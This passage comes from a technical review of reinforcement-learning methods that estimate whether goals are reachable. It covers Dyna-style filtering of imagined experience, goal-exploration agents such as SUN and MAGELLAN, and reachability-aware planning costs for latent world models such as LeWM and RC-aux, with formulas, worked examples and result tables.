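The best remedy thus depended on both the planner and the kinds of impossible goal in the environment. A designer who knows that everything in the environment is reversible needs goals from other episodes only to learn long distances. The standard mixture is a compromise for designers who don't know whether everything is reversible.

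### Filtering imagined experience in Dyna

Dyna, a 1991 design, uses its generator to train the agent instead of to choose subgoals. The agent learns to predict the next state, imagines steps it hasn't taken, and updates its values as if those steps had happened. If an imagined next state can't occur, its value is more or less arbitrary, and the update moves a real state's value towards it. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour et al. (2024) hypothesize that these updates harm the agent's policy. They call this the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, and their experiments support it. They propose a version of Dyna that never updates the values of real states towards those of simulated ones.

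Zhao and colleagues keep those updates but filter them. For every batch of real steps, their agent imagines a batch of the same size. If the evaluator gives an imagined next state less than a 5% chance of being one step away, the agent ignores that update. Earlier work had shown that filtering helps when an oracle, which knows the true answer, decides what to reject. Zhao and colleagues replace the oracle with an evaluator that the agent can learn.

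In both games, the filtered agent's values were closer to the true optimal ones and it did better on the 50 training layouts. Zhao and colleagues didn't test it on new layouts, because agents of this kind generalise poorly by design. The share of rejected updates stabilised during training. This share doesn't measure how many rejections were correct, but the filter would have been unlikely to make the values more accurate if it had mostly discarded sound updates.

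The 5% threshold suits games in which an action always has the same result. If a door opened on one try in 50, the agent would discard every imagined step through it, even if the evaluator had learned the correct probability of 2%.

### Out of this agent's reach, or out of reach

D is defined for the agent's current policy, so "never" means that this agent, acting as it does now, will not arrive. This is weaker than strict unreachability, which means that no policy has any chance of arriving. For example, the half-trained agent in the four rooms from the first section stands still in A when its goal is C. An accurate evaluator therefore puts all the probability for "from A, to C" in the last bin, although C can be reached from A in two steps.

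Predicting whether the agent will reach a target with its current policy is useful for planning, since a subgoal the agent won't reach is no use to it. An evaluator that makes this prediction is also easy to add to an existing agent, because it can learn from the agent's behavior and doesn't need a better policy than the agent has. However, the prediction would mislead a person who wants to know whether the target can be reached at all, both early in training and whenever the policy has a weakness.

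If an agent has some chance of taking every action in every state, it also has some chance of reaching any goal that some policy can reach. But that chance may be tiny. An agent that picks one of four directions at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of following a particular 10-step path between lava traps, and no evaluator trained on ordinary amounts of data will distinguish that from zero.

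Every policy fails to reach nonexistent and closed-off goals, so the measured errors for those goals are a fair test of strict unreachability. The errors for reachable goals are not, because Zhao and colleagues computed the true distances under the agent's own policy. If the agent always fails to reach a possible goal, an estimate of "never" counts as correct.

The evaluator must also be updated as the policy changes during training, because a goal that the policy couldn't reach after 100,000 steps may be reachable after a million. If the agent stopped attempting rejected goals, it might never collect the experience needed to reverse those rejections. Hindsight relabelling reduces this risk because the policy keeps learning about goals it reaches by accident.

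### Deciding what counts as arrival

The update rule needs a function that takes a state and a goal and returns 1 if the state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. In the grid games, the function is a simple comparison because every cell holds one of a few symbols, so two states can be checked for an exact match.

The function can also accept a set of states. Zhao and colleagues proved that removing impossible states from such a set never changes its feasibility. For example, a goal of "room A or the fifth room" is exactly as feasible as "room A". A set is infeasible only if every state in it is. In another experiment, they counted a goal as reached when the agent came within one step of it, so each goal became a set of up to five states. With random-walk data, the two added sources of goals reduced the errors for reachable, nonexistent and closed-off goals.

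This also gives a sensible way to treat the sliding task on which Wang and colleagues tested QRL, where the goals probably matched no real state. If success depends only on the object's final position, the goal stands for every state with the object in that position. Many of those states are reachable, so the evaluator could correctly accept the goal. If success required an exact match, the evaluator would learn to reject every goal in the task.

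The function that checks whether a goal has been reached is much harder to write for camera images. Two photographs of the same scene are never identical, so an exact comparison would make every goal look impossible. But a room with its door locked may differ by only a few pixels from the same room with the door unlocked, and a comparison loose enough to ignore those pixels will record arrivals that never happened. The evaluator then learns from these errors to accept infeasible targets, and no choice of relabelling would correct this.

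### New layouts, old rules

The tests used new layouts, so the gains show that rejection also helps in some unfamiliar situations. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which restates the method, describes these situations as novel but with "consistent dynamics". In every layout, once an agent has the sword, it cannot lose it. An evaluator that has learned this on 50 layouts can apply it to a new one. If the rules changed so that the agent could put the sword down, the evaluator would reject some targets that the agent could reach.

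Training on generated goals prepares the evaluator only for mistakes that the generator makes during training. A different generator, or the same one in an unusual layout, may make other mistakes. Zhao and colleagues expect training on goals from other episodes to work better in such cases, at least for closed-off goals. A person may also request a goal that no generator proposed and no episode contained. The evaluator is never trained on such a goal, so its estimate is a guess based on similar ones. Some of these guesses may be good, since training on goals from other episodes also reduced the errors for nonexistent goals in some of the experiments, although none of the added goals were nonexistent.

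The experiments don't test requests of this kind. Every layout had a safe route to success, and the agents used the evaluator only on states that their own generators had produced. With 16 bins, the evaluator could hardly have judged whole tasks. Crossing a 12 by 12 grid takes at least 11 steps even without lava, and detours for the sword and the shield add more, so many of the tasks must fall in the last bin.

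The thesis also relates the method to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues the wrong goal. Zhao argues that an evaluator reduces this by rejecting some problematic goals. That seems right for impossible goals, but a harmful goal that the agent can easily reach would pass the test, because the evaluator estimates only whether and when the agent will reach it.

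### An attempt on Atari games

The grids are tiny by the field's standards. A 12 by 12 layout with four combinations of items has at most 576 states, so Zhao and colleagues could compute every true distance. To test the method on something larger, they used Atari games and added the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that learns a latent world model and trains its policy on imagined trajectories.

The first obstacle was that DreamerV2 has no function for recognising when the agent has reached a target. Its encoded states rarely repeat exactly, so Zhao and colleagues treat two states as the same if their encodings are close in Mahalanobis distance, which measures a difference relative to how much the encodings usually vary. They also require the agent to predict similar values, rewards and discounts for both states. Each comparison has its own tolerance, and early trials suggested that the tolerances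 need to differ.

The evaluator then checks whether each state in an imagined trajectory could follow from the one before, and whether the agent could reach it at all from the real state where the trajectory began. The second check is for errors that build up gradually, when each step looks plausible but the sequence drifts into something impossible. If a state fails either check, training stops using its value to estimate the values of earlier states. Later states can stay in use, since a state that couldn't follow from its predecessor may still be reachable by another route. Training also stops using a state as a starting point for updates if it fails the second check.

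The evaluator's distances roughly matched the number of steps between states in the recorded and imagined trajectories. Zhao and colleagues call this the best available check without access to the truth, but it is weak. It can confirm an estimate only when a real trajectory connects the two states, so it can't confirm that one state is unreachable from another. For imagined trajectories, it also assumes that the imagined steps were possible.

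On the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 100,000 steps of play, the evaluator brought negligible gains. Zhao and colleagues suspect that DreamerV2's encodings take much of that training to settle, so the evaluator spends most of the run learning distances between vectors whose meanings are still changing. They expect a benefit in longer runs but lacked the computing power to try them. The November 2025 thesis still lists the DreamerV2 version as awaiting results for that reason. Their explanation is plausible, but it may instead be that impossible imagined states do less harm in these games than in a field of lava, in which case longer runs wouldn't help much either.

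## Exploring agents that filter out unreachable goals

The planners in the previous section needed a separately trained evaluator to reject infeasible subgoals. An agent that chooses its own practice goals can also test a doubtful goal by attempting it. But attempts take time, and most of the goals it could choose may be impossible.

### An arm that finds the limits of its reach

Baranes and Oudeyer (2012), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, had a robot practise wherever its competence was changing. Their method divides the space of goals into regions and scores each attempt from −1 (no closer to the goal) to 0 (reached). A region's interest compares the older and newer halves of its last ζ attempts:

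interest = |sum of older scores − sum of newer scores| / ζ.

With ζ = 10, a region where the first five scores average −0.8 and the next five average −0.4 has an interest of |−4 + 2| / 10 = 0.2. A region beyond the robot's reach, where every score is about −0.9, has an interest of about 0, as does a region the robot has mastered. The robot picks most of its goals in regions of high interest, and 20% at random from the whole space.

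In one simulation, an arm with 15 joints could reach less than a ninth of the goal space. The agent at first went through a period of choosing goals almost entirely in unreachable areas, but eventually most of its goals were reachable. The early regions were large and mostly unreachable, with a small reachable part at the edge. Average competence in these regions fell as failures accumulated, and under the formula a fall in competence makes a region interesting. The method still worked when the goal space was about 100 times the reachable area, but in larger spaces it did worse than random arm movements.

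The limits it finds also depend on how the arm tries to reach a goal. This arm moved its hand in a straight line, so it would have failed at any goal behind an obstacle. Baranes and Oudeyer note that a better planner could move the hand around the obstacle.

### Three tests for a proto-goal

Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals*, start from a long list of candidate goals, most of them useless. A proto-goal is any yes-or-no fact about a step, such as whether the word "water" appears in a game's message. The agent keeps a proto-goal g only if it passes three tests:

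- **Observed:** N(g) > 0, where N(g) counts how often g has happened.
- **Reachable:** max over s of V_seek(s, g) > τ₁.
- **Controllable:** average of V_seek(s, g) − average of −V_avoid(s, g) ≥ τ₂.

V_seek is the value for a policy that earns 1 when g happens, and V_avoid is the value for a policy that loses 1. V_seek is therefore the discounted chance of g when the agent tries to bring it about, and −V_avoid is the discounted chance when it tries to prevent it. The larger experiments used τ₁ = 0.5 and τ₂ = 0.1. (The paper's formula for the surviving set keeps the goals that fail the last test. This must be a slip, because the experiments discard them.)

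The table applies the tests to three proto-goals, with invented numbers.

| Proto-goal | Best seek value | Average seek value | Average chance when avoiding it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi in the top-left corner | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | Kept |
| Sunny weather | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Reachable but not controllable |
| One person in London and Paris at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unreachable |

The difference between seeking and avoiding is 0 for both the weather and the person in two cities, so only the seek value distinguishes them. An agent choosing what to practise should drop both, since practice can't help with either. But someone making a request would want different answers for the two, because a robot asked to hang out the washing when the sun shines can wait for the sun.

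The reachability test uses the best state in the data, so g passes if it is reachable from at least one state there. In the one-way-door example, room A passes because it is one step from B, even if the agent is now stuck in C. The agent partly makes up for this when it picks a goal to pursue. It samples five goals, favouring novel ones, and takes the one with the highest value from its current state.

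The controllability test has the opposite bias, because it averages over states. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, a goal more than 45 steps from every sampled state has an average seek value below 0.1. The test would reject such a goal even if the agent could reach it every time.

### Experiments with pruning

Bagaria and colleagues first used a small taxi game with 34 proto-goals, one for each possible position of the taxi, of the passenger and of the destination. At first, only goals about the taxi's position passed the filter, and later goals about the passenger's position did too. Goals about the destination never passed, because the destination changes only between episodes and the agent can't affect it. The agent learned the task faster than one that explored with random actions.

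They also checked the controllability test against known answers in three toy settings: the taxi's destination, a timer that advances regardless of what the agent does, and pixels that flicker at random. The test correctly separated controllable from uncontrollable proto-goals, and its accuracy improved with more data.

In MiniHack, a set of puzzles based on the game NetHack, the agent had to push boulders into a river to make a bridge. Its proto-goals were the words in the game's messages. It did better than R2D2, the agent it was built on, in all six versions of the task. In a puzzle from Baba Is You, where moving word blocks changes the rules, the agent learned to win within 200 million frames. Agent57, a stronger agent that seeks novelty, made no progress in that many frames, though it can solve the puzzle when given up to a billion.

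Pruning seems to have been essential in the larger games. The agent also combines pairs of goals it has mastered, and most combinations are impossible, such as a sheep in two places at once. Without pruning, these combinations dominated the goal space because they always looked novel. But Bagaria and colleagues measured pruning accuracy only in the toy settings, so how many achievable goals were discarded in the larger games is unknown.

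### SUN: reachability multiplied by novelty

SUN, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, has no separate pruning step. It scores each candidate goal by

SUN(g | s) = V(s, g) / n_g,

where V is the discounted value described in the first section and n_g is the number of times the agent has visited g. The agent pursues the candidate with the highest score. With γ = 0.99, it prefers a goal with half as many visits as its current state if that goal is less than about 69 steps away.

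By their theorem, g scores exactly 0 if no policy has any chance of reaching it from s, however novel g is. As the first section explained, a run that never reaches g adds nothing to V(s, g). If no policy can reach g, then V(s, g) = 0, so the score is 0 / n_g = 0.

Any candidate that the policy has some chance of reaching has a positive score and therefore beats every unreachable one. No threshold is needed.

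A trained network rarely outputs exactly 0 for an unreachable goal, and dividing by the visit count gives its errors more weight on rarely visited goals. Suppose a reachable tile is 10 steps away and has had 1,000 visits, so its score is 0.904 / 1,000, or about 0.0009. A closed-off tile with one visit should score 0, but if the network gives it a value of 0.001, its score is also 0.001, and the agent heads for it instead of the reachable tile. The network has also had the least training on rarely visited goals, so its errors are likely to be largest where they most affect the agent's choice.

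Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is exact only for the true value. Several parts of their system help keep the learned value close to it. About half of the training goals are random states from the replay buffer, so training includes pairs in which the goal can't be reached from the state. The network also processes the state and the goal in separate layers before combining them. When the state and the goal shared layers, the network gave positive values to unreachable goals that looked similar to the agent's surroundings.

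SUN also drops a goal if its value falls below what it was when the agent chose it, then picks another from a fresh batch. If outcomes are certain and the values are exact, each step towards a goal divides its value by γ, so the value should rise. The check catches goals that become unreachable on the way. It probably wouldn't catch the leaks through walls seen in the maze experiments, because the value could rise as the agent approached the wall and stay high while it stood there.

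### Testing SUN with unreachable goals

Two of Yang and colleagues' grid worlds contain goals that are unreachable in some episodes. ThreeRoom has three sealed rooms, and the agent starts in the third only 5% of the time. That room therefore stays novel, but the agent can't reach it in most episodes. In FourRoomStuck, the agent can enter one room but never leave it, and tiles near the entrance sometimes move the agent at random.

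Averaged over both worlds, SUN chose unreachable goals about an eighth as often as an agent guided by novelty alone, and did so only early in training. The table shows how evenly each method spread its visits, averaged over training. A score of 1 is perfectly even. AdaGoal, like DISCOVER, uses disagreement within an ensemble to find novel goals.

| Method | ThreeRoom | FourRoomStuck |
|---|---|---|
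| SUN | 0.944 | 0.977 |
| SUN, keeping one goal per episode | 0.940 | 0.969 |
| DISCOVER | 0.920 | 0.952 |
| AdaGoal | 0.901 | 0.964 |
| Random actions | 0.942 | 0.915 |

In ThreeRoom, random actions did almost as well as SUN and better than either ensemble method. AdaGoal picks the goal on which its networks disagree most, so it often picked goals in the room it couldn't enter. Each failed attempt used up an episode, and the disagreement disappeared only after every network had learned that the goal was unreachable.

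The rate of choosing unreachable goals is a limited measure of how well an agent recognises them. An agent guided by reachability alone never chose an unreachable goal, but only because it always chose the state it was already in. The experiments also didn't measure how often SUN undervalued a reachable goal. Since SUN takes its candidate goals from the replay buffer, it was never tested on goals that don't exist.

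### MAGELLAN: predicting success from a description

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model by trial and error to play a text game called Little-Zoo. A goal consists of an instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. To grow a lion, the agent must water a seed, feed the plant to a baby herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to a baby lion. If the scene has no water, the goal is impossible. In the experiments, 80% of goals were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

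MAGELLAN adds a second copy of the language model, which reads the goal and predicts the agent's current chance of success, C(g). It trains on the outcomes of the last 5,000 attempts. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the current prediction and that of an older saved version:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_old(g)|.

The agent mostly practises goals in proportion to its progress on them, much as Baranes and Oudeyer's robot did. But a new outcome also changes the predictions for goals with similar descriptions, so MAGELLAN doesn't need to divide the goals into regions. If the agent fails in several scenes without water, the predictor can lower its estimate for other such scenes.

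After 500,000 episodes, this agent succeeded at least 90% of the time on every type of achievable goal. No other method reached this level without groups defined by experts. Gaven and colleagues also compared predicted and actual success rates on goals that weren't in the training set. The table gives the average error over training.

| Unseen goals | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert-defined groups |
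|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

A method that keeps a separate record for each goal has no data for a new one, so it predicts 0. This happened to be right for carnivores, because the agent trained with that method never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN's predictions were almost as accurate as those based on expert groups. MAGELLAN's large error on carnivores came mostly from overestimating how well the agent's skill would transfer to new scenes.

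All the goals in the table are achievable, so these errors don't show how often MAGELLAN would accept an impossible one. The evidence on impossible goals comes from maps of the predictor's internal representations. By the end of training, impossible goals, including ones the predictor had never trained on, lay apart from achievable ones. The impossible goals also clustered by what was missing, such as water or a plant, which suggests that the predictor had learned some of the reasons goals fail. A few achievable carnivore goals still lay among the impossible ones, and Gaven and colleagues don't report rates of false acceptance or false rejection.

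### Why "never achieved so far" is weak evidence

Attempting goals gives these agents examples of failure, which future relabelling leaves out. If an agent wrongly accepts a goal as reachable, it will try, fail, and have a reason to lower its estimate.

A failure is stronger evidence that a goal is impossible when the agent would have been more likely to succeed if the goal were possible. Suppose 80% of goals are impossible, as in Little-Zoo. If an agent succeeds at possible goals half the time, ten failures in a row at one goal raise the probability that it is impossible from 80% to 99.98%. The random agent from the previous section had about a one-in-a-million chance of following the path between lava traps. If that path is the only way to the goal, ten thousand failures by this agent raise the probability only from 80% to about 80.2%.

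When the MAGELLAN agent had learned only to grasp objects, its predictor mixed the achievable goals of growing herbivores and carnivores in with the impossible ones. It separated them as the agent's skills improved. In another version, where the predictor and the policy shared the same trainable weights, the agent never mastered growing carnivores, and the predictor still classed those goals as impossible at the end of training.

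False rejections are harder to correct once the agent stops trying those goals, so MAGELLAN keeps choosing at least 20% of its goals at random. Carnivore goals make up only 0.1% of the total, so random choice alone leads to a carnivore attempt about once in 5,000 episodes. The method with expert groups picks a random group rather than a random goal, and one group in five is carnivores, so its random choices lead to an attempt about once in 25 episodes. This difference helps explain why the method with expert groups learned faster.

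Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified variant of SUN with a stricter rule that accepts a goal only if a chain of recorded steps leads there from the starting state. If the environment's dynamics stay the same, this rule never accepts an unreachable goal, because the agent has already taken every step in the chain. But with no steps recorded at the beginning, the rule rejects everything except the starting state and the agent never moves. Even after some random actions, it may still reject a state one untried action away. Yang and colleagues conclude that the rule needs a separate mechanism for trying new steps. They also point out that a low value estimate can mean either that a goal is unreachable or that the agent hasn't yet tried to reach it.

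An agent in these experiments can recover from a failed attempt because it gets to start again. The arm returns to a rest position, and the games begin new episodes. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that learning to reach many goals can take exponentially longer without such resets. An agent in the four rooms can discover that C has no way out by going in and trying to leave, but without a reset it would then be stuck there.

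## Reachability estimates in latent world-model planners

An agent with a good model of its environment could simulate a trip before making it. Without entering room C, it could learn that the room has no way out, so it wouldn't need a reset. Latent world models aim to make this possible from camera images by encoding each image as a vector and predicting how actions change that vector. Planners built on these models usually take a photograph as the goal, and a photograph can easily show something the agent can't bring about.

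### Planning towards a photograph

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, introduced the model on which most of the work in this section builds. LeWorldModel (LeWM) has about 15 million parameters and learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. An encoder turns each image into a vector z of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next vector from the current one and an action. The training loss is

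‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z),

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted vector and zₜ₊₁ is the encoding of the image that actually came next. With the first term alone, the encoder could give every image the same vector, which would make prediction trivial. The SIGReg term prevents this by pushing the vectors in the data towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

Planning then works as follows:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image. Call the goal's vector z_g.
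2. Sample many action sequences at random, and use the predictor to work out the vector ẑ_H at the end of each one.
3. Score each sequence by its squared latent distance from the goal, ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖².
4. Keep the best sequences, sample new ones around them, and repeat.
5. Carry out the first few actions of the best sequence, take a new image, and plan again.

This search is called the cross-entropy method (CEM). *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tested a configuration that tries 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, so it simulates 9,000 futures of 25 steps each before acting.

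### Why a plan always comes back

The planner always returns a sequence, because it picks the one with the lowest score and doesn't compare that score with a threshold. The encoder also produces a vector for any picture, including one of a fifth room that doesn't exist.

In the one-way-door example, suppose an agent in B receives a photograph of D as its goal, but can't reach D. Rooms C and D have the same wallpaper, so their vectors are close together. The squared latent distance to D is 25 from B, 4 from A and 1 from C. Even if all its predictions are correct, the planner therefore sends the agent through the one-way door into C, where it gets stuck.

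Refusing a goal whenever the lowest score is high would be unreliable. In this example the lowest score is 1, so a system using this rule would accept the impossible goal. It would also reject many possible goals, because a plan that covers 25 steps can't end near a goal 100 steps away. A high remaining distance could mean either that the goal can't be reached or that it lies beyond the planning horizon.

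A planner's failure to make progress is just as ambiguous, because the goal may still be reachable. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) constructs a control problem in which every prediction is exact and every search finds the best plan, yet the planner never moves. The same planner reaches the goal when it is given a series of nearby waypoints as targets. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026), aiming at nearby recorded images instead of the distant goal raised success on a medium-sized maze from 12% to 85%, while a more thorough search aimed at the distant goal reached only 9%. Most of the goals the original planner missed were therefore reachable, and a system that refused them would have been wrong.

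### Latent distance and the number of steps

Accurate prediction doesn't make latent distance a good measure of the number of steps to a goal. Sommer and Schilling prove this by changing the coordinates. Suppose the vectors for two goals differ from the current state's by (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both goals are at distance 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every vector by 10 and adjust the predictor to match, the predictions are as exact as before, but the first goal is now ten times as far away as the second. Multiplying the second coordinate instead would make the second goal the farther one.

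SIGReg limits this kind of stretching by pushing the vectors towards the same spread in every direction, but it doesn't make latent distance reflect the number of steps between states. Latent distance is also symmetric, so it can't represent a one-way door.

Singh measured the mismatch in a reproduction of LeWM, using TwoRoom, a simulated world in which a wall with a door separates two rooms. The table compares the distance between pairs of positions in the world with the average distance between their vectors.

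| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

As the goal gets further away, latent distance levels off early and then falls slightly, so moving away from a distant goal can improve the score. In one test with goals 100 steps away, 26 of 37 failed attempts ended further from the goal than they began. LeWM's original weights produced almost the same latent-distance curve.

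Singh doesn't explain why the curve levels off near 20, but SIGReg may be part of the reason. Two independent 192-dimensional vectors from a standard Gaussian are typically about √(2 × 192) ≈ 19.6 apart, so a latent distance of 20 may mean only that two images are unrelated. This can't be the whole explanation, because latent distance kept rising with true distance for two other models in the reproduction.

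The predictor did not cause the failures, since its error over 75 steps was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. When Singh replaced latent distance with a small network trained to estimate how many steps apart two recorded images were, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%. For pairs of positions equally far apart in space, the network's estimates averaged 24% higher when the wall lay between them, whereas latent distance was 4% lower.

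The repair worked less well on the original weights, where the learned steps raised success only from 14% to 34%. The planner scores imagined vectors, which had drifted from the real ones that the small network had mostly trained on. The study covers one environment, with one training run per model. But *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) found a similar effect with LeWM on distant goals, where replacing latent distance with a learned temporal cost raised success from 1.7% to 97.5%. With shuffled labels, success was 0%.

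### RC-aux: can the agent get there within h steps?

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains LeWM to estimate reachability directly. Its method, RC-aux (Reachability-Correction auxiliary objective), adds a small network R(z, z′, h) that outputs a number from 0 to 1, estimating whether the agent can get from z to z′ within h steps. The order of z and z′ matters, so the network can represent a one-way door.

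If z′ occurs Δ steps after z in a recorded trajectory, the label is 1 when h ≥ Δ and 0 otherwise. Suppose one trajectory goes from A to B to C, and another from D to A.

| From | To | Source of the pair | h | Label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Same trajectory, Δ = 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A | C | Same trajectory, Δ = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | A | Different trajectories | Any | 0 | 0 |
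| D | C | Different trajectories | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Li and colleagues call the second row a temporal hard negative. Without such examples, every pair from the same trajectory would have the label 1 and every other pair the label 0. The network could then ignore h and learn only to recognise whether two images come from the same trajectory.

As the last two rows show, RC-aux labels every pair from different trajectories unreachable for every h, without checking. This helps by supplying pairs such as "from C, to A" that hindsight relabelling with future states leaves out. But it also labels "from D, to C" unreachable, although the agent could follow the second trajectory to A and then the first one to C.

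Some pairs get both labels. The network trains with cross-entropy,

−y log R − (1 − y) log(1 − R),

where y is the label. The average loss is lowest when R equals the share of examples with the label 1. If the pair "from A, to C" comes up once within a trajectory for every three times it comes up across trajectories, then R should settle at 0.25 for h = 2, although the trip always succeeds. (Li and colleagues allow for class weights, which would change this number.) A low score can therefore reflect how the training pairs were sampled.

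Li and colleagues point out that labels within a trajectory can also be wrong, if the recorded agent took a detour, and they bound the error. If recorded routes are never more than c times as long as the shortest ones, then two states whose recorded routes all take more than h steps are more than h/c steps apart. With c = 3 and h = 30, the true distance is more than 10 steps. The bound does not apply to pairs with no recorded route between them, such as D and C.

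RC-aux also trains the network on imagined vectors, because the planner will ask it about those. The full loss is

Σₖ wₖ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ‖² + α · SIGReg + β · (reachability loss).

The first term replaces LeWM's one-step prediction loss and trains the model to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, as it does during planning.

### A discount for reachable plans

During planning, RC-aux looks at the imagined states along each candidate sequence. For the state after k of the H steps, it asks whether the agent could reach the goal in the remaining H − k steps. The highest answer becomes the sequence's reachability score:

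R(plan) = max over k of R(ẑₜ₊ₖ, z_g, H − k), for 1 ≤ k < H.

The planner then minimises

cost = (latent distance)² × max(m, 1 − λR(plan)),

where m is a small positive number and λ sets the strength of the discount. Here are two candidate plans with λ = 0.85, the value Li and colleagues used in their Wall environment.

| Plan | Squared latent distance | Reachability score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
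| Through the door | 10 | 0.9 | 2.35 |
| Straight at the wall | 4 | 0.05 | 3.83 |

Latent distance alone favours the plan that runs into the wall. With the discount, the planner chooses the door.

Now suppose someone has bricked up the door, and the network correctly gives both plans a score of 0. Neither plan gets a discount, so the costs are 10 and 4 and the agent heads straight for the wall. A low score never stops a plan or adds a penalty, so when no plan gets a discount, the planner does what it would have done without the reachability network.

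A score near 0 for every plan would at least be a warning, before the agent moves, that the goal may be unreachable. It could also mean that the goal is too far away for the planning horizon. Because h is an input, a system could recompute the score with larger values of h, up to the highest one used in training. If the score rises with h, the goal is probably reachable but too far away for the original horizon. Li and colleagues don't use the network in this way.

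The opposite error, a false acceptance, is also possible. On Wall, the search tries 600 sequences in each of 20 rounds, or 12,000 candidates per decision, and scores each by its most promising intermediate state. One badly overestimated state can therefore give a whole plan too good a score. The search favours plans that benefit from such errors, as does the shortest-path search in Search on the Replay Buffer.

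### What RC-aux improved

Li and colleagues tested each model on 250 episodes per task. The control is LeWM with the same amount of extra training. The table gives success rates in per cent for planning without and with the reachability score.

| Task | LeWM with extra training | RC-aux, score off | RC-aux, score on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 88.8 | 93.2 | 98.0 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 82.8 | 81.2 | 87.2 |
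| Push-T (pushing a block) | 91.2 | not given | 90.8 |
| Wall | 52.8 | 74.8 | 83.6 |
| Cube (robot arm) | 72.8 | 76.0 | not used |

Success rose most on Wall, from 52.8% to 83.6%. Of those 30.8 percentage points, 22 came from training and 8.8 from using the score in planning. Much of the gain from training came from predicting several steps ahead, which alone raised success to 69.6%, while the reachability labels alone raised it to 60.0%. The rise on Wall is therefore only partly evidence that the network can judge reachability. In TwoRoom the labels mattered more.

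Li and colleagues also trained the extra network to estimate the number of steps between two states, without h. With latent distance as the planning cost in both cases, success on Wall was 63.6%, compared with 74.8% when the network was trained on the yes-or-no question. Training on the yes-or-no question, which specifies a number of steps, evidently shaped the encoder's vectors better, but this doesn't show which network's own estimates were more accurate.

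These figures don't show R for goals the agent could never reach, or how often R was low for goals it could reach.

### Other planning costs and what their numbers mean

Other researchers have replaced or reshaped latent distance. How well the resulting measures detect impossible goals depends partly on whether they estimate the number of steps to the goal, and on how training affects their values when the goal is unreachable.

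#### Value-guided JEPA

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder so that latent distance itself becomes a goal-conditioned value. (JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is the family of models to which LeWM belongs.) They define V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖, where E is the encoder, and minimise

L_τ( −1 + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g) )

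for each recorded step from s to s′ that starts away from the goal. L_τ is a squared error that weights positive errors more heavily, like GCIVL's loss. One version replaces the straight-line distance with a quasimetric.

This number converts to steps. With γ = 0.99, a value of −40 means about 51 steps, and an unreachable goal should have a value of −100. The Bellman update can also join trajectories, so the value function could learn that D to C takes three steps. Some training goals are random states from the batch. The maze experiments used data from five mazes, so these goals probably often showed a different maze from the agent's. Training would then have included many unreachable goals, although the tests didn't examine them.

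Destrade and colleagues expect the values to be unreliable over long distances. Training rarely samples distant pairs, and discounting makes their values hard to tell apart. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the wall tasks, the agent had to find a door to the other side.

| Training of the encoder | Wall, small moves | Wall, large moves | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 55 | 89 | 54 |
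| Value, straight-line distance | 63 | 94 | 49 |
| Value, quasimetric | 71 | 96 | 63 |

The quasimetric did better even though these tasks are largely symmetric. Destrade and colleagues suggest that using a quasimetric makes the network more expressive and therefore easier to train.

#### Temporal-Distance-JEPA

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, add a Metric Residual Network d to LeWM and train it on recorded step counts. For states i and j on the same trajectory, with i before j, and a goal g′ from another trajectory, the loss averages

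ρ( d(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (j − i) ) + max( 0, m − d(zᵢ, z_g′) ),

where ρ is a smoothed absolute error. The first term fits the number of steps the recorded agent took, which may be more than the shortest route needs. The second pushes pairs from different trajectories at least m apart, and Bai and Xiong acknowledge that some of these pairs are in fact reachable.

The triangle inequality, which RC-aux doesn't enforce, should limit this error. If a network that enforces it has learned that D to A takes 1 step and A to C takes 2, its estimate for D to C can't exceed 3, however often training treats that pair as a negative.

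The push stops at m, which is proportional to the length of the short trajectory segments used in training. Training therefore only requires the estimated distance to an impossible goal to be about as large as that for a trip of similar length to those segments. Estimates rise reliably with the recorded number of steps, but Bai and Xiong note that the two need not share a scale, so a threshold in steps would need calibration.

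The planner used this cost in TwoRoom, where success rose from 97.4% to 100%, and in Reacher, where it rose from 96.0% to 97.0%. On the other two tasks, Bai and Xiong kept latent distance as the planning cost and used the step counts only to train the encoder. Success rose from 83.6% to 86.0% on Push-T and from 68.0% to 82.2% on Cube.

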